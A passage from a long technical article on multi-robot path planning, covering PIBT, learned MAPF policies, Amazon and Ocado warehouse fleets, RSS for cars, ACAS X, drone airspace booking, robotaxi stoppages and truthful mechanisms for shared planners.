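| 1 | b (arrives) | d | c |
| 2 | a | c (arrives) | b |
| 3 | d | c | a (arrives) |

Every robot reaches its goal, but R1 has to leave again so that the others can reach theirs. No planner could have all the robots at their goals at once, because robots on a ring can't overtake one another. Clockwise, the robots are in the order R1, R3, R2, but their goals are in the order R1, R2, R3.

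Okumura and colleagues prove that this works in general if every pair of neighbouring vertices lies on a loop of at least three vertices, as it does on every biconnected graph with three or more vertices. Each agent then reaches its goal at least once within $\text{diam}(G)\cdot k$ steps, where $k$ is the number of agents and $\text{diam}(G)$ is the largest distance between two vertices. For the ring, this limit is $2 \times 3 = 6$ steps.

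The proof relies on the loops. When the highest-priority agent wants to enter an occupied vertex, it can push the agents ahead of it along a loop. If the loop is full, the last of them moves into the vertex that the top agent is leaving. The highest-priority agent therefore gets closer to its goal at every step and arrives within $\text{diam}(G)$ steps. Its priority then drops, and another agent takes the top priority. This works even if every vertex is occupied.

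The theorem doesn't guarantee that all agents are at their goals at the same time, so PIBT may fail on ordinary MAPF problems. This matters little for warehouse robots that get a new task on arrival. The theorem doesn't apply in a corridor. If R1's goal is the dead end where R2 is standing, R2 can't get out past R1, and both stay where they are permanently.

Researchers have extended the rule in several directions:

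- *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) adds temporary priorities, which allow dead-end branches off a biconnected main area.
- *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) lets agents act without a shared clock, so that delays don't invalidate the plan. It requires at least one empty vertex.
- Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2019), in *winPIBT*, let agents plan several steps ahead, which makes livelock and needless detours less common.

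If a robot has to turn before it can drive, it may agree to leave its cell and still be there at the next step, as *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* explains. The pushing argument therefore needs to be changed for such robots.

PIBT needs little computation but guarantees only a loose limit on travel time. For 1,000 robots on a floor of 100 by 100 cells, the limit is 198,000 steps, or 55 hours at one second per step. Typical travel times are much shorter. On a large game map, the same number of agents took less than 1.5 times as long as necessary on average, and planning the whole trip took at most five seconds. But the agent with the highest priority always takes its own best step, even if this delays everyone else, so PIBT's plans can be arbitrarily bad (*Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025)).

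PIBT is also less local than ORCA. In a queue of 100 robots, the request to move has to pass from the back to the front, and the answer has to return to the back, before any robot moves.

### What robots can't see

Robots that can't pass on such messages lose time. *A Theoretical Framework for Parallel Lifelong MAPF Using Group Decentralized Planning* (DeWeese, Li and Qu, 2026) gives the example of $k$ robots in a line that all have to drive $k$ cells forward. A central planner moves them all at once, and they arrive after $k$ steps. Without communication, each robot has to see the one in front move before it can safely follow. Even with longer-range sensors, the last robot sets off only after about $k$ steps, so the fleet needs about twice as long.

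Limited sensing can also lead robots into a standoff. *Computing Universal Plans for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Routing Using Answer Set Programming* (2023) describes a corridor more than twice as long as the robots' sensing range. One robot waits at each end and a third is in the middle, and none of them can see another. A robot at the entrance cannot tell this corridor from an empty one. A rule based only on what the robot currently sees must therefore either keep it out of an empty corridor or sometimes send it in against oncoming traffic, in which case one of the robots has to back out later.

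Progress is still possible because robots can back out. The same paper used a central program to compute rules for particular layouts. A sensing range of two cells was enough on every four-by-four grid it tested with three robots. These tests don't show whether short-range sensing is enough on a warehouse floor.

### Planning in groups

DeWeese and colleagues propose a compromise between central and local planning. Any two robots within a distance $V$ are linked, and robots connected through a chain of links form a group. The groups plan their own moves simultaneously. Robots in different groups are more than $V$ cells apart, and two robots can get at most two cells closer per step, so they can't collide for the next $V/2$ steps, rounded down. In the line of $k$ robots, all the robots belong to the same group and can set off together.

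They also prove limits on how much efficiency is lost by planning only $H$ steps ahead. In their model, completing a task $t$ steps from now is worth $\beta^t$ times as much as completing it now, for some $\beta$ below 1. If the planner finds the best plan for its window, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\beta^H}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

Planning in groups has a similar limit on the loss, up to constant factors. The loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows, but the limit is useful only for long windows. With $\beta = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.005 for 100 steps. For 10 steps it is about 70, which is uninformative because the total value in this model can't exceed 10. The limit also applies to discounted value, not the throughput that warehouse operators care about.

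In simulations, planning in groups was up to 24.9 times faster than planning for the whole fleet with RHCR, the rolling-horizon planner from the section on central planners. Throughput was similar in many cases with few robots, and with many robots it was up to 57.7% higher than with PIBT or an overloaded RHCR. On a crowded floor, chains of links can join most of the fleet into one group. The method switches to a faster, simpler planner such as PIBT for any group above a set size, so it tends to use the simpler planner where traffic is heaviest.

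### The best joint rule

ORCA and PIBT are fixed rules designed in advance. Finding the best rules for a team whose members see different things is much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, whether or not P equals NP.

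The proof can be described as a game. A referee picks two squares of a huge board at random and shows one to each of two players, who can't talk to each other. Each player names a type of tile for their square. If both have the same square, they must name the same type, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must match along the shared edge. A player shown the top-left corner must name a particular type. The players can be sure of winning only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole board. If the referee picks each coordinate with 20 coin tosses, the board has more than a trillion squares.

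If the players could talk, they would only have to find two tiles that fit. The problem is hard because the information is split between them, so good radio contact can help a fleet more than faster computers. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if the agents together observe the whole situation and no agent affects how another moves or what it observes. Robots that block one another's way don't meet the second condition.

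This result concerns the best rules for a general model of teamwork with chance events and hidden information, so it limits efficiency. A designer can still write a simple rule and prove that robots following it never collide.

### Learned policies

Researchers can train a neural network to choose the moves instead of designing a rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, October 2026) reports tests of such a policy, trained on small maps with at most 140 agents. The tests used 10,000 agents on maps the policy hadn't seen in training. The policy is not strictly local, because a single network processes the whole map and scores the moves at every cell, but it takes less than 10 milliseconds per step.

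The table shows the number of tasks completed per step. Follower is an earlier learned policy in which each agent has a planned route to follow and chooses its moves based on its own surroundings. Its developers had tested it with up to 256 agents.

| Map | Choe's policy | Best other method | PIBT | Follower | Agents that completed no task (Choe's policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.3 | 42.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 | none |
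| Berlin | 33.0 | 30.0 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 0.63% |
| Paris | 33.2 | 30.9 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 0.34% |

A simple filter in the simulator, rather than the learned policy, prevents collisions. If the policy proposes moves that would collide, the simulator cancels them and the agents wait. This works with any network, even an untrained one, but it doesn't help agents make progress. When Choe removed the network's scores and left the rest of the system in place, throughput in the warehouse fell from 42.3 to 0.3 tasks per step, and 92% of the agents completed no task.

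On average, 63 of the 10,000 agents on the Berlin map and 34 of the 10,000 on the Paris map completed no task in 2,500 steps. Most of them kept moving but never reached their goal. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, traffic jams formed under some versions of the policy and never cleared, mainly in areas that agents had to leave the way they came in. Average throughput on the Paris map fell to 23.4 tasks per step. Letting agents choose again after a cancelled move raised it to 26.0 but didn't remove the jams.

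Choe then retrained the policy with smaller adjustments towards the end of training, and the new versions maintained their throughput in every run on both maps. This is good evidence for those two maps, but no theorem guarantees the same result on others.

In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots follow a learned local policy until a program detects that some of them are stuck. A planner then computes a short joint plan for those robots, and afterwards they return to the learned policy.

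### Central planners and local rules compared

Local rules have an advantage when a computer or network fails. If a central planner goes down, its robots can finish the moves they have already received and then have to stop, while robots that rely on their own sensors can carry on. They can also treat a broken-down robot as an obstacle and drive round it on an open floor, though in a corridor they may still get stuck behind it.

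But a local rule protects robots only from others that follow it. In the ORCA example, suppose A makes its half of the correction and B drives straight on. Their centres then pass about 0.5 m apart. Each robot has a radius of 0.5 m, so they collide unless A notices in time and makes the rest of the correction. Such cooperation isn't guaranteed between vehicles with different owners, so they need common road and air rules.

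| | Central planner | Local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information | positions and goals of the whole fleet | positions and velocities of neighbours; for PIBT, also their priorities and requests |
| Computation | grows with the fleet; finding the best plan is NP-hard | depends on the number of neighbours for ORCA and barrier rules; finding the best joint rules is NEXP-complete |
| Collision-freedom | yes, if robots keep to the planned order | yes, if all robots follow the rule and always have a permitted move |
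| Progress | yes, with a complete planner, whenever a plan exists | only under extra conditions, such as loops in the graph (PIBT) or no head-on encounters (Sinhmar and colleagues) |
| Efficiency | optimal or within a set factor, given enough time | usually no useful limit |
| A robot breaks down | the planner finds new routes for the others | neighbours avoid it, but may get stuck behind it |
| The computer or network fails | the fleet stops | robots that rely only on their own sensors carry on |

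## What warehouse fleets show

Amazon and the British online grocer Ocado run robot fleets under central control. These fleets show that one operator can coordinate hundreds or thousands of robots on an enclosed floor built for them. Collision rates are much harder to find in public sources. At least one collision, in an Ocado warehouse in 2021, started a major fire.

### Kiva's shelf-carrying robots

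Amazon's fleet began with Kiva Systems, founded in 2003. Kiva's low robots drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker, who takes out the goods without walking around. In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008), Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz describe the first permanent installation, which opened in 2006 in a Pennsylvania warehouse of the office supplier Staples. It started with 30 robots and soon had more than 150, working around the clock. The three, who all worked for Kiva, believed this was the largest fleet of autonomous vehicles in any single building.

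A central program, the Job Manager, assigned orders to workers and chose which robot would fetch each shelf. Each robot's software agent then planned a route across the grid using A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The article doesn't explain how the system kept two robots out of the same cell.

Kiva's software made each decision as it came up, using rules of thumb to estimate how efficient each option would be, rather than searching for the best overall plan. New orders arrived all day, and a site could have tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins to choose from. The best choice also depended on how the robots would get in one another's way and on the unpredictable speed of the workers. Wurman and colleagues expected any optimised plan to be fragile under these conditions.

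By 2011, several Kiva sites had more than 500 robots each, and one had 1,000. In *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems*, Enright and Wurman (2011) call the overall optimisation problem intractable but note that it splits into much more manageable parts. Kiva's engineers thus accepted something close to step 3 of the argument against large fleets, that nobody can reliably solve such problems at scale. They built large fleets anyway, because a warehouse can run well without the best plan.

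Enright and Wurman explain that once the software has picked a robot and a shelf, little can be done to shorten the trip. Having workers take several items from each shelf that arrives reduces the number of robots needed more than better routes do. Raising the average from one item to two would cut that number by about half, which would also reduce traffic.

### A million robots on many floors

When Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, Kiva's robots worked in more than 30 warehouses, according to the National Inventors Hall of Fame. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its one millionth robot and that its network covered more than 300 facilities. The total was still "more than a million" in October 2026, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that draws on an Ars Technica interview with Amazon's robotics head, Scott Dresser. Most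 of these robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up items.

No planner has to coordinate a million robots at once, because robots at different sites can't collide. Each site is a separate problem, and a site with several floors may be several problems. A million robots in 300 facilities would average about 3,300 per facility, but individual sites vary widely. Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, uses hundreds of robots, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported thousands of mobile robots inside a single multi-level storage system at a site in Shreveport, Louisiana.

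These numbers are within the range researchers have tested. Several of the planners described earlier handled 10,000 simulated agents with about a second of computing time per step. Amazon's total is therefore weak evidence of how large a single coordinated fleet can be, but better evidence that the same approach works in hundreds of buildings with different layouts.

### How Amazon models a floor

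Amazon Robotics' *DEEPFLEET* (2025) models each of the company's warehouse floors as a directed graph, whose vertices are locations and whose edges are permitted moves. A central coordinator assigns tasks to the robots. Each robot can drive forward one or more vertices, turn, load, unload or wait, and the robots don't move in step.

Graphs with one-way edges stay out of the NP-hard case when robots can always get back from wherever those edges lead. The paper doesn't state whether this condition holds, but a working floor should meet it, because a robot that keeps receiving new jobs needs a way back from every place it visits.

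The floors also have far more vertices than robots. An older Kiva simulation, for example, had 1,500 robots and 20,000 shelves. Each shelf needs its own parking space, so the robots would fill at most 7.5% of the cells even without aisles. By contrast, the hardest floor in the League of Robot Runners was 97.7% full.

Traffic can be obstructed even when robot density is low, because parked shelves confine loaded robots to the aisles. Parcel-sorting floors have no shelves in the way, but many robots may suddenly need the same drop-off point. The paper lists congestion, deadlocks and "traffic waves" among the effects that delay robots when nobody anticipates them. It gives no figures for how often deadlocks occur or how long they last.

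### DeepFleet's four models

DeepFleet is a set of neural networks that predict how the robots on a floor will move. Amazon trained them on records of its own fleets, including each robot's position, direction, goal and load. The four models differ mainly in how they represent the floor:

- The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots.
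- The robot-floor model combines each robot's recent history with a view of the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a series of images, with one pixel per location, and predicts the next image.
- The graph-floor model passes information along the edges of the floor's graph, from each location to its neighbours.

The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of training. Each model received the recent state of a floor and predicted the next 60 seconds, feeding its own predictions back in as it went. The researchers then compared the predicted paths with the real ones.

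| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after the two are aligned in time. Because of this alignment, a robot that is in the right place a little early or late adds little to the error.

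Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

$$\frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free}}}{t_{\text{total}}},$$

where $t_{\text{total}}$ is the actual travel time and $t_{\text{free}}$ is the time the same trips would take if robots could drive through each other. If trips take 100 seconds and would otherwise take 80, the delay is 20%. The error in the table is relative to the real delay. In this example, an error of 3.4% means predicting about 19.3% or 20.7%, while the image-floor model's error would mean predicting about 57%. The paper doesn't publish the real delay on Amazon's floors, which would show how much time the fleets lose in traffic.

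The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model better predicted when robots load and unload. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair because the models differ in size and training data. Still, the two models built around local interactions predicted positions best, even though they had far fewer parameters. This suggests that a robot's movement over the next minute depends mostly on what is near it, which fits the earlier point that most robots on an ordinary floor never meet.

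Predictions this rough can help forecast a traffic jam but can't keep robots apart. Kiva's shelves were about 0.9 m wide, so even the best model's average error was more than nine shelf widths. In the tests, as in Choe's, a separate rule prevented collisions. With the robot-centric model, each robot had to reserve vertices before driving through them, and it waited if another robot had already reserved one. With the image-floor and graph-floor models, when two robots claimed the same place, it went to the one with the more confident prediction.

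The paper tests only prediction and leaves uses such as rerouting robots around expected jams to future work. In its July 2025 announcement, however, Amazon said that DeepFleet would coordinate the robots' movements and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. It gave no data, baseline or explanation of how it arrived at the figure. The two publications don't contradict each other, since Amazon may use the model in ways it hasn't published, but the paper's results can't confirm the 10%.

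If the figure is right, Amazon had already deployed a million robots when their travel time was still at least a tenth longer than necessary.

### Ocado's grid and the fire at Erith

Ocado's robots drive on rails on top of a large grid and lift out the crates they need from the stack under each cell. No shelves block the traffic because the goods are stored underneath, so many robots can work close together, directed by a central system. The grid comes close to the standard model of multi-agent path finding because it has square cells, four directions of travel and no people among the robots.

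On the afternoon of July 16, 2021, a fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, after three robots collided. About 800 staff left the building, and the London Fire Brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, Bateman reports in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*. Nobody was injured. The fire was under control at 2.17 the next morning, according to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*. Logistics Manager reported that Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders.

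Early reports of the fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse said two robots had collided, while the fire brigade said the cause was still unclear, according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021). Ocado first said that a collision of three robots "appears" to have caused the fire. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) named the collision as the cause without that qualification. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Deliveries from the site resumed on July 18, and robots were filling orders on the grid again the following week.

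The statement doesn't explain why the robots collided. Several kinds of failure could have led to it:

- The planner may have sent two robots to the same cell because of a software error.
- A robot may have reported that it had left a cell when it was still there.
- A robot may have failed to brake, or may have stopped where the others didn't expect it.

Each of these would need a different remedy, and only the first would be a planning failure. Even that would be a bug rather than a result of NP-hardness, which could be the cause only if the planner ran out of time and the robots kept driving without a checked plan. Ocado's statement contains no evidence of this.

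Ocado later said that it had upgraded to a new series of robots that would prevent another fire with the same causes, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure*. The new robots may be less likely to collide, or only less likely to burn when they do. Ocado also named the disruption from the fire at Erith among the reasons for its lower earnings that year, as Retail Sector's *Ocado FY21 losses widen amid labour shortages and robotics roll-out* reports.

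Ocado's worst fire, at its Andover warehouse in February 2019, started when a fault in a battery charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid. Bateman writes that the fire lasted three days and burned the building to the ground. Perfect coordination wouldn't have prevented it, because no collision was involved. Ocado reviewed its fire safety afterwards, and it credits measures from that review with helping to contain the fire at Erith, which followed a coordination failure.

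### Jams that start elsewhere

Machines that don't drive can also cause traffic problems. Amazon's Vulcan arms take items out of shelves that mobile robots bring to them. 虎嗅网 reports that Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. The software also handed about 19% of requests to people because it couldn't plan a way to reach the item. Each failure can send the whole shelf on an extra trip and add to congestion on the floor. A path planner that takes its tasks as given can't prevent these extra trips.

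Wurman and colleagues write that a failed Kiva robot doesn't stop the rest of the floor and probably has no noticeable effect on output, whereas a failed conveyor stops everything. They give no measurements, and the effect must depend on where the robot stops.

Published worker injury rates don't show how often robots collide, since a warehouse could have many collisions between robots and few injuries, or the reverse. A 2025 study in the *ILR Review* found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind linked to repetitive work, according to *亚马逊"机器人员工"数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网).

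### How much a clean record would prove

None of the three sources, Amazon's announcement, the DeepFleet paper and Ocado's statement, gives a collision rate. The fire at Erith shows that at least one serious collision happened, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many hours Ocado's robots had driven.

Suppose an operator did publish its record, and it contained no collisions. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per robot-hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ robot-hours is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3. So $T$ robot-hours without a collision give 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/T$.

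The robot-centric DeepFleet model was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data. If a record of that length contained no collisions, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.6 per million robot-hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop operates for 8.76 million robot-hours a year, so at that rate it might have about five collisions a year. To support a claim of at most one a year, the fleet would need to run for three years without a collision.

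A large operator running a million robots around the clock would log as many driving hours in little more than a day. Amazon probably has enough data to estimate its collision rate precisely, but outsiders don't have the figure because the company hasn't included it in these publications.

Even a precise rate would hold only for the conditions in which the operator measured it, and warehouse operators choose those conditions. Wurman and colleagues write that a controlled, known environment greatly simplified Kiva's design. Kiva's robots navigate by floor markers, and the software can close part of the floor when something unusual happens. At one site, an electrician had to drive a large lifting platform among the robots to reach the rafters. Staff blocked off the area in the software, and the robots took other routes while workers kept filling orders.

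A proof covers every possible plan and delay, but assumes that brakes, sensors and messages work. Operating records include real equipment failures, but only in situations that have already come up. An operator who wants to promise that robots won't collide needs both, along with evidence that warehouse conditions will stay within those that the proof assumes and the records cover.

Some of these conditions are already changing inside warehouses. Amazon's Proteus robots carry carts through open areas where employees walk, so the floor is no longer closed. Other companies buy robots from several vendors, each with its own control system, so no single planner has the routes of all the robots.

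## Vehicles and drones with different owners

A warehouse planner can keep robots apart because it has every robot's route and every robot follows its instructions. On public roads and in shared airspace, each owner plans separately. The kind of guarantee that ORCA and control barriers provide can still hold without a common plan, as long as everyone follows the same rule, but someone has to get all the owners to adopt that rule.

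### A safe distance between cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a rule of this kind for cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a proof because test drives, like clean warehouse records, provide too little evidence about rare failures. Showing that cars cause at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a company would have to repeat the driving after any change to the planning software.

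The simplest case is one car following another. In the worst case RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the rear car needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}},$$

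or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The gap then depends on how hard the front car might brake:

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Required gap |
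|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 29.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| no limit (the front car could stop instantly) | 54.4 m |

If the rear car assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but it brakes at 10 m/s², the gap can be 5 m too short. Assuming no limit on braking would be safest, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, since no driver can know how well the brakes of the car ahead work.

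When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond. It must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap must become too short before the cars can collide, and at that moment it is still just long enough for this response to prevent a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so the rear car never hits the front one.

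For roads with several lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance. When two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, they must correct whichever distance became unsafe last. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide if all of them comply at all times. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to compute a plan for all the traffic. This works because the required responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once.

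The demands on vehicles can conflict where roads with different shapes meet, so junctions need further rules about who has priority. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prevents collisions, but only along the direction of travel. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as mainly a way to break safety down into concrete conditions that people can check.

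RSS aims to ensure that a car doesn't *cause* a collision. It can't guarantee that other cars won't hit it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to rule this out is not to drive. RSS also requires the car to try to avoid collisions that others would cause, provided that it doesn't cause another one in doing so.

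None of this guarantees that cars reach their destinations. If two cars meet head-on in a single lane, both must brake to a stop. The basic rules then allow each car to stay put or back away, but don't determine which one should back away. This is the same problem as the corridor standoff, except that the cars have different owners.

### Two aircraft at a time

Aeroplanes can't stop in flight, so they need a rule that keeps them apart while they move. ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and gives them instructions to climb or descend. It is a last resort in case air traffic control, which acts as a central planner, fails to keep aircraft apart. The instructions come from a large table that engineers computed in advance from a model of how encounters unfold.

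Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined this advice in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked out the relative positions and speeds at which each instruction is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover. Their proof assumes that two aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed and that the pilot follows the instruction within a set delay.

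Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and one must climb 30 m to clear the other. Its pilot takes 5 seconds to react to a warning. The aircraft then takes 3 seconds to reach a climbing speed of 7.5 m/s, gaining about 11 m on the way, and another 2.5 seconds to climb the remaining 19 m. The total is 10.5 seconds, nearly half of it reaction time, so a warning 10 seconds ahead comes too late.

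When Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with ACAS X's table, they found cases where the system gave advice that the theorem didn't support. Their proof establishes when advice is safe for one pair of aircraft, but doesn't show that the system always gives safe advice. It also doesn't cover a third aircraft, which could be in the way of a climb to avoid the second.

### Booking airspace in advance

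Drone operators can avoid most encounters by booking their routes. An operator asks for a series of blocks of airspace, each for a certain time, and gets them if nobody has booked them already. Otherwise it must choose another route or time. According to *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), EU rules allocate airspace to drones on a first-come, first-served basis. This is a form of priority-order planning.

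Drones can usually avoid the dead ends that make this kind of planning fail, because they can wait on the ground. In Friedrich and colleagues' model, each agent can wait in a private "garage" before it sets off, and it disappears when it reaches its goal. This makes the layout well-formed, so the agents can be planned in any order and all of them will still get a path. Real drones don't disappear when they land, so a landing pad fits the model only if each drone clears it before the next one is due.

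Bookings also need slack for wind and delays, as $k$-robust plans do. A drone flying at 15 m/s crosses a 300 m block in 20 seconds. If the operator books the block for a minute, the drone can be up to 40 seconds late, but only one drone per minute can use the block instead of three. A drone more than 40 seconds late needs a new booking in flight.

First-come, first-served scheduling does not account for urgency. A drone carrying blood to a hospital may have to wait because a parcel company filed its plan earlier, unless the rules give medical flights priority. Operators may also book airspace before they know whether they will fly.

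### Robots from several makers

Factories and warehouses that mix robots from different makers have the same problem. On October 14, 2026, ISO published ISO 21423, an international standard for communication between industrial mobile robots, the programs that manage their fleets, and equipment such as lifts and automatic doors (ISO, 2026). The standard doesn't apply on public roads.

The standard doesn't set rules for right of way. According to its official scope, it excludes navigation requirements and contains "no safety requirements". Suppose robots from two makers enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends. Their fleet managers may exchange messages about it, but they still need a rule for which robot backs out. The site owner can provide one, for example by giving each fleet its own zone or by having a single program control access to the shared aisles.

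### Robotaxis that stop

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

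Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its answer to the commission describes delays and mentions no collisions.

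A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 1,200 are waiting after an hour, and a new request waits 12 minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark areas without power, so that cars there send fewer requests.

A four-way stop doesn't guarantee progress. Under the usual American rule, drivers who arrive at the same time yield to the car on their right. If four cars arrive together, each has to yield to another, so none may go. Human drivers resolve this by waving or edging forward.

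During the power cut, some robotaxis also blocked others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. One company owned all these cars, so common ownership doesn't by itself provide a central planner.

Other stoppages show that standing still is less safe on a road than in the standard model:

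- In December 2025, two Waymos touched at low speed while turning round on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked a third, as KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports.
- On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune. Nobody reported injuries, but videos showed other vehicles running into some of the cars from behind, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.
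- In July 2026, Waymos caught in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, as Trock (2026) describes in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. In the standard model an agent can wait forever, but a car's battery eventually runs down.

In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). Neither company could have ended the standoff by replanning its own fleet unless its cars had room to move.

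### Why owners might lie

When owners share a planner, they have to report how urgent each trip is, and they can exaggerate. Suppose drone A's route crosses those of drones B and C, so either A waits for a minute or B and C both do. A minute's delay costs A's owner €3 and the other two owners €2 each. The best plan makes A wait, because that costs €3 in total instead of €4. But if the planner uses the reported costs without checking them, A's owner can make A go first by claiming a cost of €5.

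The classical remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. The planner chooses the plan with the highest total value according to the owners' reports, then charges each owner for the loss its presence causes the others. If A's owner claims that waiting would cost it €5, A goes first, but the owner must pay €4 for delaying B and C. If the owner had told the truth, A would have waited and the owner would have lost only €3.

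To see why this works in general, let $w_i(d)$ be what plan $d$ is really worth to owner $i$, and let $\hat w_{-i}(d)$ be its total value to the others according to their reports. If $d_{-i}$ is the best plan for the others without $i$, owner $i$ pays $\hat w_{-i}(d_{-i}) - \hat w_{-i}(d)$ and is left with

$$w_i(d) + \hat w_{-i}(d) - \hat w_{-i}(d_{-i}).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what owner $i$ reports. The first two add up to what the planner maximises if $i$ tells the truth, so $i$ can't do better by lying.

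This argument holds only if the planner finds the best plan, which is NP-hard. If the plan is good but not the best, an owner can gain by lying. Suppose a fast planner lets the drone with the highest reported cost of delay go first. If every owner reports truthfully, drone A goes first and its owner pays €4. If the owner instead reports a cost of €1, A waits and the owner loses only €3. The planner still prevents collisions, but the reported costs are no longer reliable.

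### Choosing from a fixed set of plans

Friedrich and colleagues solve this by having the planner choose the best plan from a limited set that the owners' reports can't influence. A lie can then change only which of these plans the planner picks. Since the planner finds the true best among them, the argument above applies. Economists call this kind of method maximal-in-range.

Their fastest mechanism works as follows:

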